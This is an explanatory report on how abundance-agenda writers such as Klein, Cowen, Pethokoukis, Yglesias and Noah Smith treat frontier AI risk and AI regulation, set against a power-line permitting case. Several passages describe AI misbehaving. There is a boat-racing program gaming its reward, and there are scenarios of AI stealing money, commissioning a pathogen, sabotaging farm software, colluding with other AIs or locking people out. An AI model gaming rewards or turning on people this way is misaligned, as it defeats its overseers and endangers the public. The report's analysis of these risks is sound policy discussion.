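# How leading abundance authors treat frontier AI risk and AI regulation

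## Who are the abundance authors, and what do they argue?

The abundance agenda is the view that government should make it easier to build housing, energy, infrastructure and new technology, and get better at delivering them itself. Its best-known advocates are American columnists, podcasters and newsletter writers. Most are liberals, with some allies among conservatives and libertarians. They argue that rules, reviews and lawsuits that have accumulated since the 1960s are largely to blame for high rents, missing rail lines and slow progress on clean power.

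Since 2023, many of the same people have taken positions on whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe and what government should require of the companies that build the strongest systems. The subject is awkward for writers who have spent years arguing that too many people can block an apartment building, because they now have to decide whether anyone should be able to block an AI model. Critics and allies disagree about whether their views on the two subjects are consistent.

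### A power line that took twenty years

SunZia is a wind farm in central New Mexico with a 550-mile power line that carries its electricity west toward Arizona and California. Planning started in 2006. According to Herschander (2026), in *How the biggest renewable energy project in US history finally got built*, its more than 900 turbines began supplying over a million homes in June 2026. The engineering was ordinary, and Heatmap's *The Long, Strange Success Story of America’s Biggest Clean Energy Project*, written in 2024 when the line was still under construction, explains why the project was taking so long.

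In June 2008 a Phoenix company, Southwest Power Group, applied to the Bureau of Land Management, the agency in charge of federal land, for a power line route. The company expected the line to carry power by 2013. But the National Environmental Policy Act requires the government to study a project's environmental effects and to consult local governments, environmental groups and nearby tribes. The bureau didn't finish its study until June 2013. About a month later the Pentagon objected that the line ran too close to a missile range. After a classified study and months of negotiation, the developer agreed to bury five miles of the line. Federal approval came in 2015, seven years into the review according to Bloomberg Law's *SunZia Project Shows Bottleneck Risk in US Clean Energy Shift*.

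The project then needed state approval. Birdwatchers feared for the sandhill cranes that winter along the Rio Grande, and in 2018 New Mexico's utility commission rejected the permit and asked for more information. A new developer, Pattern Energy, redrew the route and sought federal permission again. In January 2024 two tribes and two conservation groups sued, arguing that officials had never properly studied the cultural importance of Arizona's San Pedro Valley. A federal judge ruled that they had sued too late, and they planned to appeal.

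Construction of SunZia began in 2023, according to the Miami Herald. The project took about seventeen years to reach that point and about three more to build. Permitting explains much of the seventeen years, but the project also changed owners and had to rearrange its financing.

*Permitting* means the approvals and reviews a project needs before construction can begin. *Vetocracy* is the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's word for a system in which so many parties can block or delay a decision that little gets done. A long power line is a clear example. According to Heatmap, its developer needs consent from every state, county, city and landowner on the route, whereas a natural gas pipeline needs permission from only one federal agency. *State capacity* is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. The Obama administration approved the SunZia power line, yet the Biden administration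 put it first on a list of priority power lines. John Podesta, who worked on climate policy for Biden, was astonished to find it there because he thought the matter had been settled in 2014.

The objectors caused delay, but some of it made the project better. Pattern's new route avoided both the missile range and the largest bird populations, and Audubon Southwest, a bird conservation group that had opposed the line, came to support it. This complicates the abundance argument, as its more careful proponents admit.

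### What the book *Abundance* argues

The best-known statement of the abundance agenda is *Abundance*, a book published in March 2025 by two journalists, Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* and Derek Thompson, then of *The Atlantic*. Klein and Thompson (2025) argue that a better future depends on building and inventing more of the things people lack. They call America's shortages "chosen scarcities", meaning that policy produced them and different policy could end them.

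Their economic argument starts with subsidies. For decades, they write, Democrats gave people money or vouchers for housing, health care and education but paid little attention to whether there was enough of each to buy. When supply cannot grow, a subsidy raises prices or forces rationing. The median American home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020.

Klein and Thompson argue that supply stopped growing for political reasons. Postwar builders polluted the air and water, and Congress responded with environmental laws that they consider well intentioned. Those laws now delay clean energy projects. Klein and Thompson blame both parties for the result, describing "a right that fought the government and a left that hobbled it", but they direct most of the book at the left because they are liberals and think liberals might listen.

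Thompson gave a longer version of this history in an interview for the Lawfare podcast with DiResta, Frazier and colleagues (2025), *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order*. He said that liberalism moved in the 1960s and 1970s from a politics of building to a politics of blocking, in which doing good meant suing to stop things. He described a council meeting in Durham where a woman opposed new housing because a resident might feed an apple to her diabetic or pre-diabetic horse. He proposes housing "by right", under which the city approves any proposal that meets the building code, without further hearings.

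Thompson agrees that for housing this is deregulation. Asked why he was not simply a libertarian, he answered that he and Klein have explicit goals and think only government can meet many of them. His favorite example is Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that produced a Covid vaccine in about ten months. Officials funded several vaccine technologies at once because they did not know which would work, arranged for special glass for the vials, then bought the doses and gave them away. His counterexample is the $42 billion that Congress set aside for rural broadband under Biden, which in his telling built almost nothing because states could not get through the paperwork. The agenda therefore calls for both fewer obstacles for builders and a government that can do difficult things quickly. A writer can be more committed to one of these aims than the other, and that difference matters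 when the subject is AI.

In *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Klein also distinguishes obstacles that exist because people want them, as when neighbors do not want an apartment block, from those that arise through drift. San Francisco once announced a public toilet that would cost $1.7 million, and Klein found that seven, eight or nine agencies were involved in the process, which nobody had asked for. When his host, the economist Tyler Cowen, pressed him for the objection that troubled him most, Klein said the agenda has no settled way to handle voice. People should be able to tell their government that a project will harm them, but those who turn up to object are seldom representative, and the people who would live in the unbuilt housing are absent.

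Outsiders describe the book somewhat differently. The Environmental Law Institute, in *An “Abundance” of Questions*, treats it mainly as a case for cutting back environmental reviews so that power lines, wind farms and solar plants can go ahead sooner. Henry Farrell, in *The Abundance Debate We’re Not Having*, reads it less as a policy program than as a question about whether supply can solve our problems. His reading is closer to how Klein and Thompson present it. It also helps explain why people who share the outlook can disagree so widely about AI, since they can't determine how dangerous a technology is by asking about supply.

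AI became part of the abundance argument fairly late. Thompson first set out the idea in a 2022 article in *The Atlantic*, which mostly concerned medical supplies, housing and energy. He told Publishers Weekly, in *A Path Forward for Liberals*, that reporting for the book led him to extend the idea to science and technology.

Klein and Thompson present AI mainly as a source of plenty in the book's introduction and the opening of its first chapter. They begin with a scene set in 2050, when AI, labor rights and economic reforms have cut poverty and shortened the working week. Pay has not fallen, because society shares AI's profits on the ground that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. They later praise Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, which includes AI among the technologies of a world without scarcity, but warn that such technologies could also speed up inequality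 and despair if policies and institutions are unjust. Their list of things still to invent includes AI that adapts to how each child learns. They then use the AI industry as evidence about cities. The leading companies outside China are within a few miles of one another in California, though their engineers could in principle work anywhere, and Klein and Thompson argue that even the much-mocked Bay Area parties matter to how ideas spread.

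In these passages, the danger Klein and Thompson describe is an unfair division of the gains, and they do not mention human extinction or engineered pandemics. They come closest to a view on regulating a hazardous technology when they discuss nuclear power. They note that the United States started and finished only three new reactors between 1973 and 2024, and they blame the federal government for failing to weigh risk properly. They do not apply that lesson to AI there. Their views on AI risk come from columns and interviews.

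### The writers and why they are included

Klein and Thompson head the liberal group. Matthew Yglesias, who founded Vox with Klein and others and now writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*, belongs in it because he was arguing for more housing long before the book existed. Thompson told DiResta and colleagues that Yglesias's work was among the writing that had been "utterly formative" for the book. Noah Smith, an economist by training, has argued for building more homes, factories and power plants in his newsletter *Noahpinion*. Jerusalem Demsas became known for reporting on the housing shortage and then founded *The Argument*, an online magazine where Thompson is a columnist. Kelsey Piper also writes for it. This report includes her partly for her ties to these writers and partly because she was covering the dangers of advanced AI at Vox years before most political columnists took an interest.

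Two abundance authors are on the right or libertarian. James Pethokoukis wrote *The Conservative Futurist* and publishes *Faster, Please!*, a newsletter in favor of economic growth and new technology. Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University and co-writes the blog *Marginal Revolution*, has called for "state capacity libertarianism", which combines free markets with a government strong enough to do its own jobs well. Klein and Thompson name both as people on the other side who want complementary reforms.

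The remaining three are AI policy writers who share the critique of permitting. Dean Ball writes *Hyperdimensional* and worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025. His early 2024 Hyperdimensional post, *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, attacks an AI safety bill but praises its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, for his record on housing. Samuel Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and used to work at the Niskanen Center, which Klein and Thompson also list among their allies. Zvi Mowshowitz writes very long weekly surveys of AI news and is much more worried about human extinction than most of the others. He also founded Balsa Research, a small nonprofit that works on shipping law, housing and environmental review, all typical abundance causes.

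Only some of these authors apply the abundance label to themselves. Klein and Thompson chose the word for their book and use it for their own politics. Pethokoukis opens *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* (2026) by greeting his readers as fellow "pro-growth/progress/abundance Up Wingers", "up wing" being his term for optimism about technology. Klein applied the label to Cowen, telling him in their Conversations with Tyler interview that state capacity libertarianism was a version of abundance politics. The other seven are included for their arguments about housing, energy and permits, whatever they call themselves. The label fits Ball, Hammond and Mowshowitz most loosely, and it would be a mistake to quote any of them as speaking for an abundance movement.

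### The words for AI risk and the kinds of AI rule

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. SB 1047, the California bill that Ball attacked and the governor later vetoed, originally covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, plus models of similar ability. *Catastrophic risk* is the chance of mass death or comparable damage. The bill text that Hyperdimensional quotes listed weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, and acts by a model on its own that do as much damage and would be crimes if a person committed them. *Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Some of these writers take catastrophic risk very seriously but think existential risk is far-fetched. *AGI*, artificial general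 intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Speakers define it differently, so two forecasts of AGI by 2030 may not predict the same thing. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

Proposals to regulate frontier models mostly come in four kinds:

- Transparency rules make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, as California's SB 53, signed in 2025, has done since January 2026.
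- Liability rules let courts hold a developer responsible for harm that its model causes or helps someone to cause.
- Licensing forbids a company to train or release a model until the government approves it.
- A pause stops everyone from developing models beyond some level, either for a fixed time or until developers can meet some condition.

Licensing is the kind of AI regulation most like a building permit, and writers who dislike permits react most sharply to it. Actual bills combine different kinds of regulation, so people who agree on the categories still disagree about which one a particular bill belongs in.

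### What counts as evidence of a writer's view

A signed column is better evidence of someone's views than a remark in an interview, because the columnist chose the subject, had time to think, and expects readers to hold them to what they wrote. People in conversation exaggerate, play devil's advocate and answer questions they have barely considered. Cowen regularly plays devil's advocate as an interviewer. In the same interview, he asked Klein why a true abundance agenda would not abolish Medicare and Medicaid and spend the money on science and birth subsidies, while conceding that this could never happen. He asked to find out what Klein thought, so the question is poor evidence of what Cowen would vote for. Likewise, a guest's opinion on *The Ezra Klein Show* should be attributed only to the guest. Transcripts also add small errors, such as "Plonk" for the physicist Max Planck in Lawfare's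 automatic transcript.

Newsletters are a harder problem because many put part of a post behind a paywall. Pethokoukis wrote one such post in May 2026, after the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had alarmed Vice President Vance and the administration had begun to consider formal oversight. The free portion ends just after he raises the idea of approving new models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, to which he responds, "Yikes." The title makes it clear enough that he prefers grading models to requiring permission for them, but his reasons are behind the paywall.

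A writer's silence on a bill is even harder to interpret. Several of these writers cover housing or economics most weeks and AI only occasionally, so one who never mentioned a bill may have opposed it, liked it or not noticed it.

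## What did they say about AI catastrophe in 2023 and 2024?

In March 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a stronger model called GPT-4. The same month, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter that, according to Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, asked every AI laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Klein and Cowen published essays on AI risk that March. Pethokoukis argued for speed in his book later that year, and Yglesias did not write about AI risk until August 2024.

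### Klein: slow AI down by demanding better AI

In *This Changes Everything*, a New York Times column of March 12, Klein (2023) noted that nobody understands AI systems in detail. Their builders can explain that the systems predict the next word from patterns in their training data, but cannot trace why a system produces a particular answer. The systems were also improving very quickly, he wrote, and many of the builders were themselves afraid. In a 2022 survey he cited, AI experts gave a median 10 percent chance that people would lose control of advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Klein, who had been visiting AI developers in the Bay Area since 2018, asked who would work on a technology with those odds. Many developers told him that they felt responsible for bringing a new form of intelligence into the world.

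His other main premise was that AI would make events move faster than people can deliberate, and Covid had shown him how much breaks when that happens. Companies were racing one another, so any firm that slowed down alone would fall behind. He concluded that either society had to adapt much faster or governments had to make a collective, enforceable decision to slow the technology, and that even both might not be enough. In *My View on A.I.* (2023), a podcast commentary a week later, he warned that change would soon come far faster than is safe for society.

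This argument does not depend on superintelligence. If AI brings fraud, job losses and hacking faster than institutions can respond, Klein's conclusion follows even if extinction is impossible. He gave no *p(doom)*, slang for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The experts' survey answers are weak evidence about what will happen, and he used them mostly to question why the experts carried on.

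In April, Klein turned to remedies in *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023). Engineers kept telling him that they wanted regulation, especially if it slowed them down. He thought the European Union's draft AI Act was inadequate because it regulated AI by use, such as grading papers or scoring credit, and a general model has no single use. The draft also relied on systems staying within their assigned uses. As a counterexample, he described a program that OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game by rewarding high scores. The program circled endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. People call this gap between what designers want and what a system does *alignment risk*. Klein argued that reducing it requires regulating the model itself.

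Klein's list of priorities began with *interpretability*, the ability to see what is happening inside a model. He wrote that he wouldn't let anyone build a nuclear plant without reliable readings of whether the core was about to explode, though he was unsure whether AI was like that plant. He also wanted stronger security at AI companies, proper testing by public institutions, some liability for developers, and limits on AI companions that manipulate people into buying things. On testing, he praised the Federal Aviation Administration without reservation and called the Food and Drug Administration "arguably too rigorous", though very good at keeping unsafe products off the market. Klein, who two years later co-wrote a book about what imperfect rules had done to housing and energy, ended by telling regulators not to fear imperfect rules that slow a young industry.

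In July 2023 Rob Wiblin interviewed Klein for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that tackle major global problems. Wiblin asked how best to slow frontier AI development. Klein answered that "We're going to slow you down" was a weak political position, and that requiring AI systems to meet some standard before release was a strong one. He thought policymakers in Washington were more afraid of slowing innovation than of letting it move too fast. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had named his plan for AI "SAFE Innovation". Klein also said that most people did not see chatbots as deadly, whereas everyone had known since Hiroshima what nuclear weapons could do. But he argued that Americans already accepted that a product must work properly before a company sells it. If Congress required interpretability, he said, companies would have to slow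 down because none of them knew how to provide it.

Klein said it might be possible to win a demand for interpretability strict enough to make the major systems "null and void right now". This would have been harsher than the pause he thought unwinnable, because the open letter would have left GPT-4 on sale and stopped only the training of stronger models. His proposal would have been easier to win support for only if nobody understood its effect, and the industry's lobbyists surely would have.

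It also depended on a distinction that he tended to blur. A guest on a Lawfare podcast separated an *explanation*, which makes sense to people but may not be causally correct, from an *interpretation*, which describes the actual mechanism. Schumer was asking for explainability. Klein himself had pointed out in April that a model forced to explain itself predicts what its listeners want to hear. A law requiring explanations would therefore have slowed nobody, while requiring interpretations would have amounted to a ban in 2023.

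He was more measured about the other tools. He compared liability for AI to liability for a microwave oven, whose maker is not responsible if someone hits a person with it but is responsible if it explodes when a four-year-old pounds on all the buttons. By that standard, he said, a company would be negligent to release a model that could really help someone build a bioweapon, since it knows that users can get around its safeguards. He didn't think the models of 2023 were that capable. He liked audits in principle but doubted that auditors understood the models, and he worried about "audit-washing". He had gone back and forth on licensing, which he thought made obvious sense if a company was building a weapon but looked like a gift to Google, Meta and Microsoft if it was building a consumer product.

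Klein was most enthusiastic about public spending. When Wiblin raised the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI safety, which Samuel Hammond had written about in Politico, Klein disliked the name but supported the idea. He also wanted several hundred AI experts inside government, and perhaps billion-dollar prizes for AI that solves scientific problems. These proposals depend more on the government's ability to carry out projects than on its power to restrict AI, and they resemble what he later praised in Operation Warp Speed.

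In July 2026, 1,134 AI insiders signed a letter about controlling the pace of AI development. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools that would make slowing possible, but did not ask any company to slow down at that point. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists other proposals from that summer, including an agency modeled on the FAA that could halt a dangerous release. Klein was right that the demand would mostly take the form of tests and institutions. But the signers argued openly for being able to control the pace, which he had expected to be a losing message.

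### Cowen: nobody can forecast this, so go ahead

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, agreed with Klein that AI would transform society and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The essay first appeared on his blog on March 27 as *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most living Americans have known neither radical technological change nor serious physical danger from abroad. AI is ending the first condition, and the second is under strain.
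2. Nobody foresaw the long-run effects of fire, the printing press or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
3. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, extinction included, and the right attitude is "radical agnosticism".
4. People who keep arguing about the future grow gloomier, because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to say how a society will hold together.
5. Refusing AI would not bring back the old calm. It would forgo great benefits and might leave China to build the technology.

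Cowen concluded in an essay that "we should take the plunge." Noah Smith called the essay very good the next day, though he thought radical change had begun more than a decade earlier. Cowen acknowledged some risk. He supported alignment research and had paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures, his grant program.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring that the outcome was uncertain.

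Alexander then looked for a better version of the argument and rejected three. The first was that inventions rarely kill everyone, so the *base rate*, the frequency of such an outcome in similar past cases, is near zero. He replied that one could equally count the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one, which would put the base rate near 100 percent. The second was that extinction is one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1 percent chance. He replied that the starship could also have a hundred possible purposes, and that anyone could halve the danger by inventing another hundred. The third was that a claim nobody can prove counts as false. He recalled that some doctors had reasoned this way early in the coronavirus outbreak about whether the virus spread between people. He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent and complained that Cowen's phrase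 "distant possibility" could mean almost any number.

I think Alexander wins on Cowen's third premise.

 

Ignorance about a technology's future is no reason to call any particular outcome unlikely, and counting scenarios tells us less the more of them a person can list. But Alexander's reply has the same problem he found with counting scenarios. He wrote that someone with total uncertainty about a statement should give it 50 percent, but that figure depends on how the statement is worded. He also gave his 33 percent figure there without defending it.

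Alexander did not address Cowen's fifth premise, which is the better argument. Cowen described a choice between AI and whatever happens without it. That choice depends on the difference between the two risks, and a world without advanced AI could still have wars, pandemics and a more powerful China. But Cowen needed forecasts to compare them. He expected the good to outweigh the bad considerably and AI to extend American power, and he ruled out international cooperation. If nobody can foresee where AI leads, those predictions are as doubtful as the ones he told his readers to ignore.

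According to the summary of his May 2023 EconTalk interview, *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Cowen also thought the worriers were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain risk. That objection would stand even if Alexander were right about the probability, since not every government power is a good remedy for a real danger.

In October 2024, Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution (2024) carried a general argument against people who expect a disaster but do not expect markets to fall beforehand. On this view, they are predicting that no further evidence will persuade a single investor, which is a bad sign for their case. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) answered a similar challenge from Cowen by noting that the investment advice he had received from people worried about safety was mostly bullish, such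 as to buy Nvidia shares. That advice is consistent with their worry, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to expect large profits first, and a bet that pays out after extinction is worthless.

Cowen closed by claiming that Americans had designed, or at least tolerated, a decentralized society so that they could take plunges like this one. Alexander called this nonsense. He joked that America was built to strangle innovation and had finally met a problem that only obstructionists and overactive regulators could solve. The SunZia power line, for example, faced seventeen years of delay. Two years before *Abundance* came out, Alexander's joke raised the awkward question of whether the obstruction that abundance authors criticize might be useful against AI risk.

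### Pethokoukis: speed is the safety measure

Cowen thought the risk of going ahead with AI was worth taking. Pethokoukis went further and argued that going faster reduces the risk. He made this argument in *AI acceleration*, a Faster, Please! post from about January 2025 that restates a main point of his 2023 book, *The Conservative Futurist*. The post draws on a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Philip Trammell of Stanford, who modeled how growth affects the risk of extinction.

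Aschenbrenner and Trammell gave two reasons why speed might help. If a stage of technology is dangerous, a society that passes through it quickly spends less time exposed. And as people grow richer they will pay more for safety, so the danger first rises and then falls. They called this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern some economists see in pollution. Pethokoukis added an argument about resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. He wrote that rich countries can deal with problems as they happen and don't need perfect foresight, which is impossible anyway.

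A little arithmetic shows how much depends on where the danger lies. Pethokoukis's example is a development path of ten steps that takes either five years or twenty. Suppose the danger comes from time, at 1 percent a year. The total risk is then

$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

over twenty years, but only about 5 percent over five. Now suppose the danger comes from each new step, at 1 percent a step. Ten steps carry a risk of about 10 percent at either speed. If hurrying leaves less time for testing and doubles the danger of each step, the risk on the fast path rises to about 18 percent. The rates are invented, but they show that speed helps only when the danger comes mainly from waiting.

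Early nuclear weapons, Pethokoukis's example, fit the first case fairly well, because they were dangerous as long as they sat in arsenals without good safeguards. AI developers mostly fear the second case, in which a new model has abilities or aims that nobody anticipated. Engineers had told Klein that competition was making them cut corners, and Pethokoukis himself reported Aschenbrenner's warning that racing through an explosion in AI abilities would create extreme risks.

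The wealth argument also assumes that someone is in a position to plan. Aschenbrenner and Trammell wrote of "a planner's willingness to pay for safety", but rival companies are not in a position to plan, and Pethokoukis wrote that rich countries could solve problems "assuming adequate governance". Resilience also doesn't help against extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

Pethokoukis reported a contrary result from the Stanford economist Chad Jones. Jones found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain. Even infinite wealth might not justify the risk of extinction, because extra money matters less and less to someone who already has plenty, while extinction takes everything. Jones made an exception for AI that lengthens human lives, because more years of life directly offset the chance of losing them.

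Pethokoukis didn't oppose all regulation. He distinguished targeted rules from a broad slowdown of AI, and he discussed Aschenbrenner's proposals for tighter laboratory security, government oversight through partnerships with companies, and faster approval for computing infrastructure. Still, he ended by warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", a much stronger claim than his evidence supports.

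### Yglesias: the real argument is about superintelligence

By August 2024, Yglesias was tired of hearing people sort the AI debate into "doomers" and "optimists". In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) argued that both labels were wrong. He wrote that few of the people raising safety concerns think humanity is doomed. They think a powerful technology could do terrible harm if companies develop it carelessly, and want them to be careful. He compared them to people who support regulating electric utilities. Unregulated power plants would cause unacceptable pollution and death, but nobody calls their regulators "electricity doomers".

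He said that most of the supposed optimists do not expect AI to become all that powerful. Some think AI is a bubble. Others think it is a good business, like mobile phones or social media, and apply the opinions they already held about antitrust, bias or start-ups to it. He called this camp "normalizers" and described most optimists as "superintelligence skeptics".

The two sides mostly disagree in their predictions about the technology. O'Reilly's newsletter *Skepticism isn't the same as doomerism* (2024) summarized Yglesias's essay and reported his conclusion that the debate depends on how likely one thinks it is that somebody will build a superintelligence soon. Yglesias left that question open. He wrote that four years of rapid progress did not guarantee a fifth, and that many ordinary regulatory questions would still matter in a world without superintelligence.

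His description of the worriers fits the proposals of the time better than it fits their beliefs. SB 1047, then before California's legislature, would have required developers to take "reasonable care," an ordinary legal term. But Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33 percent, which is short of certain doom but far above the risks of a power plant. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* describes as perhaps the most influential person in the AI risk community, had called for a halt with no end date.

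Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries about AI more than most, thought Yglesias was mostly right. In *AI #78*, his survey of that week's news, he said there were only a handful of true doomers and agreed that most unworried people do not take future AI seriously. Two years later, in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), he wrote that nearly all the measures under serious consideration required little sacrifice and were worth adopting even without superintelligence. But he added that people who expect superintelligence soon will want measures that require real sacrifices. The utility comparison fails at that point, because regulators learned to control smoke by watching its effects and could correct their mistakes, but nobody can count on a second attempt with a system that escapes human control.

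Yglesias's account of the optimists fits Cowen and Pethokoukis poorly. They are two of the best-known optimists among the abundance authors, and both expected AI to bring enormous change and wanted it sooner. Cowen called AI a "truly major, transformational technological advance", and Pethokoukis discussed superintelligence as a serious prospect. Yglesias allowed for exceptions, but he meant people who yearn for machines to replace humanity, which neither man does.

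### Capability, forecasts or government?

Klein wanted the tightest rules of the four, though he told Wiblin that he had "a fair amount of scepticism" about AGI arriving soon. Cowen expected AI to be a turning point in history and wanted to go ahead with it. Their positions conflict with Yglesias's account of his fellow abundance authors, which implies that those who expected the most from AI would be the most cautious.

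Klein and Cowen also had surprisingly similar views on forecasting. Klein told Wiblin that he found the question "almost unbearably speculative" and that he did not trust any view he held about how fast AI would advance. Pethokoukis, too, thought perfect foresight was impossible.

They disagreed mainly about what government can do when nobody knows what is coming. Klein wanted it to hire experts, fund research and set standards before the danger was clear, because he expected Congress to act only after something went wrong and then use whatever ideas were available. Cowen feared what the state would do with the extra power and saw no prospect of agreement between countries. Pethokoukis was content with targeted rules and relied on growth to pay for the rest. Yglesias thought familiar kinds of regulation could handle much of the problem, unless superintelligence was close.

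Klein told Wiblin that new institutions could keep up with AI if it improved gradually. But if it improved very rapidly, he said, policy would lag so far behind that there would be almost nothing to do "but hope for the best".

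## Who has grown more worried since, and why?

Noah Smith has changed his mind the most and has explained the change publicly. In 2023 he thought chatbots could not end humanity. By early 2026 he put the chance that AI would cause extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10 percent. Derek Thompson also changed his mind, but about whether AI is a financial bubble, not whether it is dangerous. Klein still takes existential risk seriously but now thinks talking about it is a poor way to reduce it.

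### Smith in 2023: a chatbot can only talk

A *large language model*, or LLM, is the kind of text-predicting system behind ChatGPT. Smith (2023) claimed in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* that LLMs were not AGI and that even a very good one had no plausible way to kill everybody.

Smith supported the first claim by comparing chatbots to the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve. People who see the hand assume an arm is attached, and people who have a good conversation assume a whole humanlike intelligence is behind it. But the language models of the time couldn't do physics or play Go, and they did nothing until somebody typed a question. Smith accepted that a real AGI might kill us, but he wasn't sure that anyone would ever build one or that chatbots brought it any closer.

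For the second claim he listed the ways humanity could die out fairly quickly and asked how a chatbot might cause them:

- To start a nuclear war, a chatbot would need an officer foolish enough to ask it whether to launch and then do as it suggested.
- Robots do not act by reading paragraphs of text, so a chatbot could not command an army of them.
- A chatbot could probably teach terrorists to make a terrible weapon. But it would be repeating what it had picked up from websites, books and papers, and a determined person could find the same material with a search engine.
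- A chatbot might talk people into war or mass suicide, but cults, drugs and despots already do that. If our weapons are vulnerable to bad influences, the remedy is to secure the weapons.

He also expected a warning, because he thought a rogue chatbot would probably first talk someone into something stupid but survivable, such as betting all their money on GameStop shares, and people would then be on their guard.

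One reader commented that almost nobody held the view Smith was attacking. People who worked on AI safety feared what companies would build next, not the chatbots of 2023. The chatbots showed them how fast the field was moving. Smith had in fact conceded that Yudkowsky was not talking about the products then on sale.

A bigger weakness in Smith's argument was that it depended on what AI companies chose to build. He quoted a scenario, partly Yudkowsky's, in which AI systems steal money from a bank, order a dangerous germ from a laboratory under a false identity and pay someone to release it. He wrote that language models couldn't do most of this "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do," but over the next three years AI companies built and trained them to use computers.

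### What he missed

In *My thoughts on AI safety*, posted on December 15, 2025, Smith (2025) was still not very afraid that superintelligence would destroy humanity. He knew of no law of the universe that ruled it out, but one could say the same of synthetic biology or even social media. He thought a species that refused new technology because it couldn't rule out destruction would never have taken up farming.

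Two months later, Smith sounded very different. His *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026) starts with an accidental bite from his pet rabbit. If the rabbit had been a tiger, he would have died, which is why most people keep pets weaker than themselves. He wrote that humans would soon be living beside something more intelligent than themselves, and would be "sleeping next to a tiger" for the rest of their lives.

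Much of his evidence concerned *agents*, programs that keep applying an AI model to a task until they finish it. One of Spotify's chief executives had said that the company's best developers no longer wrote code. Some CNBC journalists with no programming experience had used AI to recreate the app Monday, and its maker's share price promptly fell.

Readers asked Smith what had changed his mind, and he answered a few days later in *Updated thoughts on AI risk*. His first explanation was that his rabbit had been ill and he was in a bad mood. He had always expected something more intelligent to take over from humanity one day, and he still thought it would probably look after people, in a much nicer version of how the United States treats Native Americans now. But he had also become much more worried about AI killing enormous numbers of people.

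Smith wrote that his mistake in 2023 was to treat language models and chatbots as the same thing. A chatbot is only one way to use a model. Computer code is also a language, so a model can learn to write it, and in one respect code is easier to learn than English because a computer can check whether a program works. He thinks the most important advance was a form of *reinforcement learning* in which software tests the model's answers and training makes the successful kind more likely. By early 2026 people could describe a program in plain English and leave an agent to write it, a practice called *vibe coding*.

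This undoes most of the 2023 argument. A model that only talks needs a person to carry out every step of a plan, but one that writes and runs programs can carry out many steps itself wherever a computer controls the money or machinery.

### Robots, tractors and viruses

Smith went through three ways AI might kill people on a vast scale and judged how hard each would be.

Hunting people down with robots would be the hardest. To do without humans, an AI would have to control its own reproduction, from mining minerals to making chips, data centers and more robots. Robots were still crude in early 2026, and he thought models also needed a much longer memory before they could survive alone. He added that an AI advanced enough to do all this would understand that peaceful cooperation is better than genocide, since smarter people and richer societies tend to be more peaceful.

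That last reason is weak. He himself likened a robot takeover to what European settlers did to Native American civilization, and the settlers came from the richer societies. Peace between rich countries may also depend on each being able to hurt the other, which people could not do to an AI that controlled the physical world. His better reason for putting robots lower on the list is that there is still time to prepare.

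It would be easier for an AI to starve people. Nearly every tractor, harvester and food-processing machine in the developed world runs on software, and Smith expects AI to write all of it soon. An AI could then stop the machines by hacking them or sending a malicious update, and people would begin to starve within a few weeks. Smith was annoyed with himself for missing this in 2023, because E. M. Forster had used the idea in his 1909 story "The Machine Stops."

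The danger grows if people forget how to program. Smith cited a randomized trial by Anthropic in which software developers learned to use an unfamiliar code library, some with AI help and some without. The developers who had help scored 17 percent lower on a quiz about ideas they had used minutes before. The result suggests how the skill could fade, though it can't be used to predict how many programmers a country will have in ten years.

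Still, farm software was not his main fear. Several companies make powerful AI, and none has kept a monopoly even briefly. If the system that writes code for tractors goes rogue, people can probably use another company's system to repair the tractors. This fails only if the AIs collude or the rogue one locks everybody out.

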